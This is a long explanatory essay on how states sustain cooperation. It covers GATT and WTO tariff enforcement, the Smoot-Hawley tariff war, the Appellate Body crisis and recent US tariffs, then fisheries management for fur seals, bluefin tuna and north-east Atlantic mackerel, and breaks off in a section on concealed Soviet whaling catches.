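Governments need trade agreements because a country does not always gain by opening its market. *The Economics of GATT* (Staiger 1999) explains why, using a theory that Staiger developed with Kyle Bagwell. (Twenty-three countries set up GATT, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, in 1947, and the WTO succeeded it in 1995.) When a large country taxes an import, foreign exporters cut their prices to keep selling there, so they bear part of the cost of the tariff. The country then pays less for its imports relative to what it earns from its exports, which economists call an improvement in its terms of trade.

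Suppose two equal countries, A and B, each sell the other a product that the buyer can't make. Without tariffs, the price is 50 and each country buys 50 units. If A imposes a tariff of 20, and buyers and sellers respond equally to price, A's consumers pay 60, B's exporters receive 40 and sales fall to 40 units. A's consumers lose 450, but its government collects 800 in tariff revenue, so A gains 350 overall. B's exporters lose 450. The table shows each country's gain or loss compared with free trade.

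| | B has no tariff | B charges 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no tariff** | 0, 0 | −450, 350 |
| **A charges 20** | 350, −450 | −100, −100 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and permanent retaliation deters a tariff if δ is at least 350/450, or about 0.78. The threat is credible because retaliating cuts B's loss from 450 to 100. Unlike a country that retaliates by polluting, B can punish A alone and keep trading freely with everyone else. Exporters notice a new tariff as soon as they have to pay it, so the detection lag is short. Subsidies and product standards are harder to judge.

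GATT's two main principles limit this temptation. Under reciprocity, a government lowers its barriers in return for a comparable cut by its partner. The most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule requires it to charge the same tariff on a product from every member. This protects a country that has made concessions for access from being undercut by a later deal between other members. In eight rounds of talks, members cut average tariffs on industrial goods from over 40% to below 4%, which is deep cooperation by Downs and colleagues' standard.

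In *GATT-Think* (2000), Bagwell and Staiger judged the theory's predictions broadly compatible with GATT's design and some of its history, though the theory was their own. The theory does not explain every low tariff. A small country buys too little to move world prices, so its tariff mostly hurts its own consumers. Governments may also sign trade agreements to resist pressure from industries at home, and Staiger and Guido Tabellini found some evidence of this in American tariff decisions. A government with either motive has little reason to raise its tariffs when another country defects.

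### The tariff war of 1930

In June 1930 President Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Act, which raised the average American tariff on dutiable imports by about six percentage points. By autumn 1929, 35 countries and colonies had already protested. *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War* (Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke, 2021) used quarterly trade figures for 99 economies to measure how trade changed after the Act passed.

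Canada put extra duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of its imports from the United States. Spain raised its tariffs on cars, tyres and film equipment. After allowing for the general fall in each country's imports, Mitchener and colleagues estimated that American exports fell by 28% to 33% to the countries that retaliated and by 15% to 22% to those that only protested. Some of the protesting governments or their consumers may therefore have retaliated quietly.

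Many countries had promised the United States MFN treatment, but they found ways to single it out. They raised tariffs on goods that came mainly from America, especially cars. Czechoslovakia allowed each favoured country to send it 750 cars, a limit that restricted American makers but not French ones. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that the United States had almost no net gain or loss from the trade war by 1931, while the retaliators lost roughly 8% to 17% of their gains from trade.

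The tariff war did not cause most of the collapse in world trade, because the Depression had already destroyed much of the demand. The economic historian Douglas Irwin estimated that American imports, which fell by 41% between mid-1930 and mid-1932, would have fallen by 32% even if tariff rates had not changed. He also suspected that many foreign governments raised tariffs for domestic reasons. Retaliation punished the United States but did not quickly restore cooperation. No institution could rule on whether a tariff was a violation or how large a response it justified, so each government decided for itself.

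### How the WTO controls retaliation

WTO members may not retaliate on their own judgement. Hoekman, Mavroidis and Saluste (2020), in *Informing WTO Reform*, describe the procedure that they must follow:

| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The injured member asks the other for talks | 60 days, after which it can request a panel |
| Panel | Independent experts rule on the facts and the law | 6 months, or 9 if they need longer |
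| Appeal | The Appellate Body reviews the panel's legal reasoning | 60 days, or 90 if it needs longer |
| Compliance | The loser changes its law or policy | A "reasonable period", which the parties or an arbitrator set |
| Compliance review | If the parties disagree about the change, a panel rules on it | Further months, and possibly another appeal |
| Retaliation | An arbitrator sets a limit, and the winner may raise tariffs up to it | Until the loser complies |

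Panels often overrun their deadlines. Retaliation must be equivalent to the continuing harm, so a single violation can't set off an unlimited trade war. This limit also lets a rich member keep an illegal policy by putting up with the retaliation.

Under GATT, a losing government could block the ruling against it. The United States lost patience with this and threatened countries with tariffs under Section 301 of its Trade Act. In the negotiations that created the WTO, other governments accepted strict deadlines and compulsory rulings, hoping the United States would stop acting alone. A WTO ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

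The European Union's banana import rules favoured fruit from former colonies over Latin American fruit, much of it sold by American companies. The United States, Ecuador and three other countries complained to the World Trade Organization in 1996 and won in 1997. The EU revised its rules, but not enough to comply. The United States then asked to retaliate against $520 million of European exports a year, and the arbitrators allowed $191.4 million. In April 1999 the United States imposed 100% duties on European goods worth that amount, including handbags. The two sides reached a deal in 2001, and the United States lifted the duties.

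If the harm had been $191.4 million a year from the start, the United States would have lost about $600 million between its complaint and its retaliation, none of which it could claim back. *The effectiveness of the WTO dispute settlement system* (Reich, 2017) pointed out that a losing government can therefore profit from delay, and can deter future complaints by gaining a reputation for delaying. With a three-year wait before retaliation, the lowest δ that deters cheating in the tariff example rises from 0.78 to 0.92.

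### Who complies, and who can retaliate

Few disputes get as far as the one over bananas. By the end of June 2003, governments had made 295 requests for consultations, and 77 of the 89 adopted rulings had found a violation. Only 13 cases had gone to a compliance panel, and arbitrators had set the level of harm in seven. Later figures also suggest that retaliation is unusual. *Dispute settlement* (2019), a chapter of the WTO's annual report, records four new requests in a year for arbitration on how much retaliation to allow.

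WTO officials have often put compliance with rulings at about 90%. That figure probably overstates enforcement, because a loser may comply late or only in part, and a winner may give up. But if losing governments routinely ignored rulings, far more disputes would have reached the last stage, retaliation. The low number that did is consistent with the threat of retaliation working, at least among members able to carry it out.

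Small WTO members can seldom retaliate effectively. In the banana dispute, Ecuador won the right to retaliate against $201.6 million of European trade a year, slightly more than the United States won, but never used it. Higher tariffs on European machinery would have raised costs for Ecuador's own firms and barely affected Europe. Because retaliation on goods alone would have been weak, the arbitrators also let Ecuador suspend some protection for European intellectual property.

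Poor countries also hesitate to complain. Reich found that the least developed countries made up about 22% of the membership and had filed one complaint, by Bangladesh against Indian duties on its batteries. Based on their share of world trade, about 0.5%, one would expect about three. Lawyers are expensive, and a government that depends on a rich country for aid or special market access may not want to offend it. Zejan and Bartels found that donors tended to reduce aid to countries that filed complaints against them. Bangladesh won its case without a panel, though, because India withdrew the duties.

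### A veto over the appeal court

The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear an appeal, and appointments require consensus, so a single government can block them. American officials had complained for years that the body invented obligations governments had never accepted. The Obama administration blocked some reappointments, and the first Trump administration blocked every replacement until the body lost its quorum in December 2019. The Biden administration kept the block in place.

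A losing government can now stop a ruling from taking effect by filing an appeal that nobody can hear. This restores much of the veto that losing governments had under GATT. In February 2026 the United States appealed against a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits to the Appellate Body, which it had itself disabled. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States had just blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to fill the vacancies. By June it had blocked the proposal 98 times.

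In 2020 the EU, China and 20 other WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement as a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. Participants can appeal to arbitrators in disputes with one another, and more members have since joined. But the arrangement can't stop the United States or any other outsider from appealing to the Appellate Body.

Governments have used the system less since the crisis began. They filed an average of 19 complaints a year from 2010 to 2019 and 8.5 a year from 2020 to 2025, according to the *Global Trade Update (March 2026)* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. Some probably saw little point in winning a ruling that the loser could block. A fall in violations is an unlikely explanation, given how many trade restrictions governments introduced. Some governments still use the system. The WTO's annual report,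 summarised in MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026), counts 13 new disputes in 2025, up from 10 the year before.

### The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced what he called reciprocal tariffs. *The World Trade Organization at a Crossroads* recounts his administration's complaint that the MFN rule was unfair to the United States. Before the announcement, the average American MFN tariff was 3.3%, compared with 5% in the EU and 7.5% in China. But under GATT, reciprocity means a balanced exchange of concessions, not equal tariff rates. The United States openly abandoned the MFN rule for much of its trade by charging different rates to different countries, though it claimed that the WTO's national security exception covered the tariffs.

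Only some of America's trading partners retaliated as the simple model predicts. China matched the American increases until its tariff on American goods reached 125%, and both governments then cut their rates in May. Canada retaliated but later withdrew many of its tariffs. The EU prepared countermeasures but suspended them, and in July it accepted a 15% American tariff on most of its exports. Many smaller countries negotiated without retaliating. A government that depends on American troops or customers may lose more from a longer conflict than it would gain from a counter-tariff.

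Most of them also continued to trade with one another under the rules. The share of world goods trade on MFN terms had fallen from about 80% to 72% by September 2025, according to WTO data in Khaleej Times' *Tariffs cause 'unprecedented' disruption to global trade rules, WTO chief says* (2025). A year later it was still about 72%, as Staiger, now the WTO's chief economist, told the Mail & Guardian in *WTO caught between flexibility and predictability, says chief economist* (2026). The United States accounts for roughly 13% of world goods imports, so its tariffs alone could explain the entire drop.

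More recent WTO monitoring is less reassuring. Members introduced 333 restrictive or similar measures in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to WAM's *New trade-restrictive measures surge but WTO members step up trade facilitation efforts* (2026). Those affecting imports covered 8% of world imports. Import measures of this kind introduced since 2009 and still in force covered 21.3%, the highest share on record. Members also took 466 measures to make trade easier, although many were temporary responses to disruption around the Strait of Hormuz. WTO rules allow some restrictions, such as duties against unfairly cheap imports, so trade can face new barriers and still count as MFN trade.

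### What ministers decided in 2026

The WTO's ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026. They ended the meeting without an overall declaration or agreement on their main priorities, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026). They adopted a decision on small economies and one on special treatment for developing countries under the rules on product and food standards. SEATINI Uganda (2026), a trade policy group, counted only those two decisions, but a correction by the Third World Network, a campaign group critical of the United States, adds a third, on fisheries subsidies. Ministers sent the proposals on WTO reform back to Geneva for more work.

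They also failed to renew a 28-year-old ban on tariffs on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software. The United States had first asked for a permanent ban, while Brazil wanted an extension of about two years. The US Trade Representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030. The Third World Network blames the United States for lowering multilateral commitments while pursuing its own priorities. Either way, a few governments could block a decision that most would have accepted.

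Some WTO members went ahead without the rest. Sixty-six agreed on interim arrangements to bring an e-commerce agreement into force among themselves, and 23 promised not to tax one another's electronic transmissions, according to ABS News Service's *WTO Launched Study on Future of World Trade* (2026). Like the interim appeal system, these deals preserve cooperation among the members that join, but they don't include everyone.

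### Reciprocity or American power

The four questions have different answers for the tariff war of 1930, an ordinary WTO dispute and the recent American conduct.

| | Tariff war of 1930 | Ordinary WTO dispute | United States since 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was the defection?** | A broad tariff increase | A policy that breaks WTO rules | Use of a legal veto, then tariffs outside the MFN rule |
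| **How did others find out?** | Congress debated it openly | Exporters and governments noticed | Washington announced it |
| **What did they do?** | Some retaliated and others only protested | They sued, and occasionally retaliated | A few retaliated, many bargained, and some set up their own appeals |
| **Did cooperation last?** | It collapsed, largely because of the slump | It usually held | It shrank, and enforcement became weaker |

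This record gives some support to the theory that cooperation needs a hegemon. The United States led the creation of the postwar trading system and pushed for the WTO's stricter enforcement. It also took part in more disputes than any other member, having filed 114 complaints and faced 130 by May 2017. When it withdrew its support, 130 other members could not restore the appeal court. According to *MC14*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States has also not paid its WTO dues for 2025 and 2026, which cut the organisation's budget by over 11%.

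But American dominance does not explain when cooperation held. The United States was already the world's largest economy in 1930, when it started a tariff war. The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued that it could have led then but was unwilling. A theory that requires a willing hegemon is harder to test, because its defenders can explain any failure by saying the strongest state was unwilling. Cooperation also continued over the decades in which economic power became less concentrated. Low- and middle-income economies raised their share of world trade from 23% in 1995 to 45% in 2024, while most trade stayed under WTO rules. Keohane's argument that regimes can outlast their founder's dominance fits this evidence better.

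The 72% figure is weaker evidence for reciprocity than it appears, because small countries may keep tariffs low to avoid hurting themselves rather than out of fear of retaliation. The stronger evidence comes from the EU, China and Japan, which are large enough to shift some of the cost of a tariff onto foreigners. If they had abandoned MFN tariffs towards one another on a large scale, the share would probably have fallen much further. American enforcement can hardly explain their restraint, because the United States is itself breaking the rules.

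They also have a lot to lose. WTO economists estimate that world output would be 6.9% lower if a patchwork of free-trade agreements replaced the organisation, though the WTO has an interest in that conclusion. *A plan to revitalise the WTO*, by the former EU trade official García Bercero, calls on the EU to build a coalition of middle powers to lead reform. Such a coalition could keep tariffs low and settle disputes among its own members, but it could not make the United States comply. Reforming the WTO's common rules would still require American consent.

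## Fisheries: shared stocks, quota disputes and unregulated fleets

When the United States raised its tariffs, other countries could keep trading with one another on the old terms. Countries that share a fish stock can't protect themselves from a defector this way, because a fleet that ignores the catch limit takes the fish that the others left to breed.

### Why fleets race for fish

Suppose a tonne of young fish left in the sea this year will weigh 1.5 tonnes next year. A country that owned the whole stock would wait. But if ten countries fish it equally, each can expect to catch only a tenth of those 1.5 tonnes, or 0.15 tonnes, so it does better to take the tonne now. Waiting is better only for a country that catches more than two-thirds of the stock. The ten countries can therefore fish out the stock even if they all want it to survive.

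Coastal states control fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores, but many fish cross those boundaries or live on the high seas. Governments manage most of these stocks through regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs), which are treaty bodies for a region or a group of species. Scientists estimate the size of a stock and advise how much the fleets can safely take. The members then agree on a total allowable catch and divide it into national quotas, usually based on past catches or how much of the stock lives in each country's waters. Each government shares out its quota among its vessels and reports what they land. Other members can partly check those reports using satellite trackers, onboard observers and port inspections.

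Most RFMOs let a member lawfully exempt itself from a catch limit by objecting to it. In 1995 the RFMO for the north-west Atlantic gave the European Union a quota of about 3,400 tonnes of Greenland halibut. The EU objected and set its own quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada responded by seizing a Spanish trawler, the *Estai*, in international waters. The settlement gave the EU a larger quota than the original one and put an observer on every vessel.

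Shipowners can also avoid the rules through their choice of flag. On the high seas, a vessel is governed by the country whose flag it flies, and an RFMO's rules bind only the countries that accept them. An owner can register a vessel in a country that has not joined, or that doesn't check what its vessels do. Such a registration is known as a flag of convenience. Officials group this unregulated fishing with illegal and unreported fishing, under the term IUU. *Estimating the Worldwide Extent of Illegal Fishing* (Agnew et al., 2009) puts the illegal and unreported catch at between 11 and 26 million tonnes a year. The range is wide because hidden catches are hard to count.

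### Paying sealers to stop

Northern fur seals breed on a few islands in the North Pacific and spend the rest of the year at sea. The United States controlled the largest breeding colony, on the Pribilof Islands, while Russia and Japan controlled smaller ones. Hunters on land could pick out young males, which the herd could spare because one bull mates with dozens of females. Canadian and Japanese crews hunted at sea, where they killed nursing mothers and lost many of the seals they shot. An arbitration tribunal restricted American and Canadian sealers in 1893, but its rules did not bind Japan, whose fleet moved in. The Pribilof herd may have numbered two million or more when the United States bought Alaska in 1867, but by 1912 American officials counted about 216,000.

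In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain, which acted for Canada, signed the North Pacific Fur Seal Convention and banned sealing at sea. The United States and Russia each promised 15% of the skins taken on their own islands to Canada and another 15% to Japan. Japan promised each of the other three 10% of its own smaller harvest. The United States also advanced $200,000 each to Britain and Japan. All four closed their markets to skins taken at sea. These markets included London, the centre of the trade, so a newcomer would have struggled to sell its catch.

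An invented example shows why the agreement held. Suppose that sealing at sea earned Canada the equivalent of 1,000 skins a year after costs, and that stopping it let the American island harvest grow to 20,000. Canada would then get 3,000 skins for staying in port, and the United States would keep 14,000 after paying Canada and Japan. Canada would lose its payment if it resumed sealing at sea, and the sealers would return if the United States stopped paying. Each country could therefore punish the other for defecting, and both got more from the agreement than they gave up.

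The United States suspended its own commercial killing for five years, and the Pribilof herd grew to about 550,000 by 1920 and about 1.8 million in the 1950s. Japan gave notice in 1940, complaining that the seals ate fish its fishermen wanted, and left in 1941. The four countries adopted a similar agreement in 1957. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) treats the convention as a rare success. The circumstances were unusually favourable, because only four countries mattered, officials could count the seals when they returned to the same beaches each summer, and most skins passed through one market.

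### Bluefin tuna: from "disgrace" to recovery

Fleets from dozens of countries fish for Atlantic bluefin tuna, and a single large fish can sell for thousands of dollars. The International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT) is the RFMO that manages the fishery. In the mid-2000s, fleets in the Mediterranean netted whole schools and towed them alive to cages for fattening, which made the catch hard to measure. ICCAT's members set a limit of 29,500 tonnes for 2007, although its scientists had advised about 15,000. The scientists later estimated that the fleets had caught about 61,000. In 2008 an independent panel commissioned by ICCAT reported that the commission's management of the fishery was widely regarded as an "international disgrace".

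Over the next few years, members shortened the season, raised the minimum catch size, retired vessels and put observers on the largest boats and at the farms. They cut the catch limit to 13,500 tonnes for 2010 and 12,900 for 2011. From 2008, each consignment needed a catch document tracing the fish from the vessel through the farm to the buyer. Japan bought most of the catch, so sellers who cheated and could not produce the document risked losing their largest buyer. ICCAT members had also used access to their markets in the 1990s, when they banned bluefin imports from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose flags many unregulated vessels flew. Panama then joined ICCAT and got its ban lifted.

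The threat of a trade ban probably helped too. In 2009 Monaco proposed banning international trade in bluefin under the treaty on endangered species. ICCAT's members made their deepest cut that November, while the ban still looked possible. Governments rejected the proposal in March 2010 by 68 votes to 20.

ICCAT's scientists estimated in 2014 that the spawning stock (the total weight of adult fish) in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean had grown from about 150,000 tonnes in the mid-2000s to about 585,000 in 2013, though they warned that the size and speed of the increase were uncertain. Some of the recovery was luck, because an unusually large number of the young fish from 2003 had survived. The members raised the catch limit in stages, to 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025. Cheating continued. In 2018 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that it had helped break up a ring that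 it thought was selling about 2,500 tonnes of illegal bluefin a year. But illegal catches of that size are a small fraction of the excess catch in 2007, and the stock could grow despite them.

### Mackerel: agreement on the total, but not on the shares

Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic migrate through the waters of the EU, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands, Iceland and Greenland. Russia also fishes for them on the high seas. These governments rarely hide what they do. Each announces its own quota, and the quotas add up to more than the stock can sustain.

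The dispute began when the stock's summer feeding migrations started to change in the late 2000s. Thünen-Institut's *Erläuterung des ICES Advice für 2026* attributes the change to a growing stock and a changing climate. Iceland's catch rose from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008 and 159,263 in 2011. Countries with a long history in the fishery wanted shares based on past catches, while Iceland had good reason to prefer shares based on where the fish now fed.

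The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), a scientific body, advises these governments on catches. The table uses rounded figures from ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). All columns except the last are in thousands of tonnes.

| Year | Catch that ICES advised | Sum of declared quotas | Actual catch | Spawning stock (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
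| 2010 | 527–572 | 885 | 877 | 8.9 |
| 2014 | 927–1,011 | 1,392 | 1,402 | 12.9 |
| 2018 | 551 | 998 | 1,024 | 8.7 |
| 2022 | 795 | 1,188 | 1,047 | 5.3 |
| 2024 | 739 | 991 | 898 | 3.2 |
| 2025 | 577 | 761 | 755 (forecast) | 2.7 |

Catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39% since 2010. But most fleets roughly kept to the quotas their own governments had set, so counting only breaches of national rules would make the fishery look well run. In some years the governments agreed on the total catch. According to Baird Maritime, a trade publication, they set the 2025 total at the 576,958 tonnes that ICES advised, then declared quotas that added up to 32% more.

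Overfishing was only one cause of the mackerel stock's decline. *Mackerel indicators point downwards* (Quentin, 2026) reports that Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, of Norway's Institute of Marine Research, attribute the fall between 2013 and 2022 mainly to fewer young fish joining the stock. They add that fleets also caught more than ICES recommended. A stock with few young fish needs lower catches, and governments that could not agree on shares were badly placed to make the cuts. By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen below 3.07 million tonnes, the level below which ICES expects it to reproduce poorly.

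Governments also had a reason to allow large catches while they negotiated, because large recent catches support a claim to a large permanent share. PelAC (2025), a council that advises the European Commission on these fisheries, called the excessive unilateral quotas a major factor in the overexploitation of the stock. In Fearon's bargaining model, holding out only delays the benefits of a deal, but here it also reduces them because overfishing depletes the stock in the meantime.

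In September 2025 ICES advised catching at most 174,357 tonnes in 2026, 70% below its previous advice. That December, Britain, Norway, the Faroe Islands and Iceland agreed on their shares. The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) gives Britain 30.55% of the total, Norway 26.40%, the Faroes 12.00% and Iceland 10.50%. The arrangement runs through 2028, after which a party can leave with 12 months' notice.

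The four countries came closer to agreeing on shares by using a total catch limit of 299,010 tonnes, 71% above the scientific advice. Their 79.45% share comes to about 237,600 tonnes, which alone exceeds the catch ICES advised for all countries combined. ICES had estimated a 50% chance that the stock would still be below the critical level in 2027 if fleets followed its advice, and a 57% chance if they caught 299,010 tonnes. On those estimates, the higher limit added a moderate risk, provided that the fleets kept to it.

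The coastal states had no agreement that would make them keep to the catch limit. According to World Fishing, the mackerel deal would hold their fishing to about 107.5% of the limit, compared with almost 118% without it. Russia, which is not one of them, claimed another 22.5%, bringing the total to about 130%. Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports that the EU's fishing industry complained that the deal rewarded countries for years of inflated quotas and left too little for the EU and Greenland. The EU based its own provisional quota on a total of 156,921 tonnes. The European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) reports that talks among all the coastal states in March 2026 made no progress.

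ICES's latest advice, from September 2026, allows a mackerel catch of 352,938 tonnes in 2027, a rise of 102%. It puts the spawning stock at 3.2 million tonnes. In *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026), Ian Gatt, who chairs a Scottish industry group, says the improvement vindicated the limit set for 2026. One new estimate is too little evidence for that. The uncertainty range for the 2025 estimate was 2.0 to 3.8 million tonnes, which includes the new figure, so the stock may hardly have changed. The advice doubled mainly because the estimate rose above the critical level, below which ICES recommends much steeper cuts. *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (Havforskningsinstituttet, 2026), from the Norwegian institute where Johnsen and Salthaug work, calls the recovery weak and places the stock only just above that level.

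NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) describes the same advice as an 11% cut. The two descriptions are compatible if the 11% is a cut from the expected 2026 catch, the kind of comparison ICES made the year before. In that case, the fleets were on course to take about 397,000 tonnes, roughly a third more than even the four countries' limit.

The six coastal parties accepted a new total quota for mackerel in London in October 2026 but again failed to divide it, as Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту* reports. If their claims and Russia's stay at about 130% of the total, the quotas for 2027 will sum to about 459,000 tonnes. The same dispute affects blue whiting and herring. Catches of the three stocks exceeded scientific advice by about 7.5 million tonnes over the past decade, according to Marine Stewardship Council figures in Fishnews' *ИКЕС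 повысил рекомендации по скумбрии, путассу и сельди*. All the fisheries for these stocks have lost the council's sustainable seafood label, and the governments still have not agreed on their shares.

### Closing ports and cutting subsidies

A vessel can change its flag, but it still has to land its catch. Under the Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, a foreign fishing vessel must request permission to enter port and declare its catch and licences. If the port's government has enough proof that the vessel fished illegally, it must refuse entry or admit the vessel only for inspection, and then inform other governments and the relevant RFMO. More than 80 parties have joined the agreement. China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, joined in 2025.

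The best evidence that port controls work comes from cod in the Barents Sea. ICES estimated that fleets took well over 100,000 tonnes of unreported cod there in 2005. In 2007 the members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), the RFMO for the region, began refusing landings of frozen fish unless the vessel's government confirmed that the vessel had a quota for the catch. By 2009 ICES's estimate of unreported catch had fallen to zero. Norway and Russia tightened other checks in the same years, so port controls can't explain the whole decline.

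In 2026 NEAFC used this kind of sanction against one of its own members. Russia had set itself a mackerel quota of 67,548 tonnes, and in June the other members voted to limit its catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They also barred their vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceeded the limit or taking fish from them at sea, according to PerishableNews' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026). The EU, Britain and Iceland went further and closed their ports to such catches. The measures took effect on 28 August over Russia's objection, and the EU had already turned vessels away that summer, as The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026) reports.

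In November NEAFC's members adopted the 2027 limit by majority vote. Russia, which voted against, was allowed 1,765 tonnes and faces penalties for exceeding that, according to Fishnews' *НЕАФК дала рекомендации по промыслу на 2027 год*. Like the first allowance, this is 0.5% of the total. Russia is an easier target than Norway or Britain because its relations with most of the other members are already very bad. But it can land mackerel at home, and the sanctions have gaps. The Faroe Islands, which trade fishing rights with Russia every year, transferred 8,080 tonnes of mackerel quota to it in 2025 or 2026, more than five times the first NEAFC allowance. Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet* reports that the Faroese government intends to continue its annual talks with Moscow.

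Governments can also stop paying fleets to overfish. *Updated estimates and analysis of global fisheries subsidies* (Sumaila et al., 2019) estimates that governments gave their fishing industries $35.4 billion in 2018, including $22.2 billion in subsidies that increase fishing capacity, such as those for fuel. The WTO's Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies, in force since September 2025, bans support for IUU fishing, for fishing on overfished stocks unless the subsidy helps to rebuild them, and for high-seas fishing where no RFMO has authority. It does not restrict most capacity subsidies, and it binds only the members that accept it. It lapses after four years unless WTO members adopt wider rules or decide to keep it. A government found to have broken it can also appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case.

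### How common failure is

*Failing the high seas* (Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly, 2010) reviewed 18 RFMOs and gave them average scores of 57% for their rules on paper and 49% for the condition of their stocks. About two-thirds of the high-seas stocks the RFMOs managed were depleted or overexploited. Governments often create or strengthen an RFMO because a stock is already in trouble, so the poor condition of the stocks does not show that the RFMOs were useless.

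Later evidence is more encouraging for the most valuable species. *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health* (Juan-Jordá et al., 2022) tracked the extinction risk of 18 oceanic species from 1950. The risk to tunas and billfishes rose for nearly six decades, then fell as managers reduced fishing. It kept rising for sharks, which RFMOs regulate much less. This comparison is more informative than a single score because tunas and sharks live in the same seas and are caught by the same fleets, although the sharks are often caught by accident.

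The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's 2025 review of 2,570 marine stocks found 35.5% of them overfished. Among the main tuna stocks the share was only 13%, although fleets from many countries fish them and much of the catch comes from the high seas. Some tunas breed fast enough to withstand heavy fishing, so management explains only part of the lower share.

### Recovery and decline compared

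| | Fur seals | Bluefin tuna | Mackerel |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What was the defection?** | Sealing at sea before 1911, and Japan's lawful exit in 1941 | Loose limits, illegal catches and flags of convenience | Lawful quotas that sum to more than the limit |
| **How did others find out?** | They saw the ships and the skins, and Japan gave notice | Scientists estimated it, and catch documents later helped | Governments announced it |
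| **What did they do?** | Paid the sealers and closed their markets | Cut quotas, inspected and restricted trade | Negotiated, made partial deals and penalised Russia |
| **Did cooperation last?** | For 30 years | It was shallow, then became deeper | It remained partial, and the stock fell by 79% from 2014 to 2025 |

In both recoveries, governments agreed on how to divide the catch, and buyers could refuse fish from anyone who took more than their share. Better detection can't explain the difference between these cases and mackerel, because mackerel quotas were public throughout. The number of countries can't explain it either, since ICCAT had far more members than the mackerel talks had parties. The EU is a large market for the other coastal states in the mackerel dispute, but it has mostly held back from trade measures. It did ban imports of Faroese herring and mackerel in 2013, after the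 Faroes more than tripled their herring quota, and lifted the ban a year later when they reduced the quota.

Settled shares seem to matter more than friendly relations. Norway and Russia have divided Barents Sea cod by a fixed formula since the 1970s. In October 2026 they agreed on quotas for the following year during disputes over access to fishing grounds and ports (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*). Britain and the EU have much better relations but still cannot agree on how to divide mackerel. However, Barents Sea cod has only two main claimants, and two parties can bargain more easily than six.

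The timing of an agreement also matters. In the 1980s, fleets from several countries caught more than a million tonnes of pollock a year in an area of high seas in the middle of the Bering Sea. The fishery collapsed before the governments concluded a treaty to manage it in 1994. In November 2026 the six parties again set the catch at zero for the following year, according to Fishnews' *Лов минтая в анклаве Берингова моря остается под запретом*. The part of the stock they use as a guide is still far below the 1.67 million tonnes at which they would reopen the fishery. Everyone complies, but the fish are still so scarce after more than thirty years that no one has much reason to cheat.

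## Whaling: concealed catches, legal exemptions and the moratorium

Governments concluded the Bering Sea pollock treaty after the fish had gone, but whaling had a treaty much earlier. Fifteen nations signed the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling in December 1946, yet whalers nearly wiped out several populations over the next 25 years.

### A treaty that let whalers inspect themselves

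The convention set up the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which can change the rules on catches, seasons and protected species by a three-quarters majority. A member that objects within 90 days is exempt from the change, and one objection gives the other members extra time to object. A government may also issue permits to kill whales for research, and catch limits don't apply to these whales.

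Each government inspected its own ships. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* (2014), members could report their own whalers' infractions to the commission but had no procedure for reporting infractions by other members' whalers.

For decades the IWC set its Antarctic catch limit in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, so whalers could fill the limit with any species still open to hunting, however rare. The convention also barred the commission from dividing the limit into national quotas, and the fleets raced each other in what delegates called the "Whaling Olympics".

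In 1958 the five main whaling countries began negotiating shares among themselves. Norway and the Netherlands left the convention for a few years during the dispute. In the 1959–60 season the fleets took 15,512 units, although the last agreed limit had been 14,500. At one point the Dutch held up a deal over a difference of 10 units. They eventually won a share worth 900 units, but their fleet caught only 457 the following season. As with mackerel, the stock shrank while governments argued over shares.

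### The Soviet catches

At first the Soviet Union publicly supported conservation. In the mid-1950s its delegates said they were surprised that seven countries had objected to a lower catch limit. Soviet fleets, however, had been breaking the rules and falsifying their reports since 1948.

Ivashchenko and Clapham, two marine biologists, reconstructed the true catch from formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers and scientists. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them, or about a third. (Other counts differ slightly. Their own 2015 paper puts the unreported catch at 178,811.)

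| Soviet catch | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback whales, Antarctic | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right whales, Antarctic | 4 | 3,368 |
| Minke whales, Antarctic | 17,079 | 49,905 |
| Sperm whales, Antarctic and North Pacific | 207,339 | 273,827 |
| Fin whales, Antarctic | 52,931 | 44,960 |

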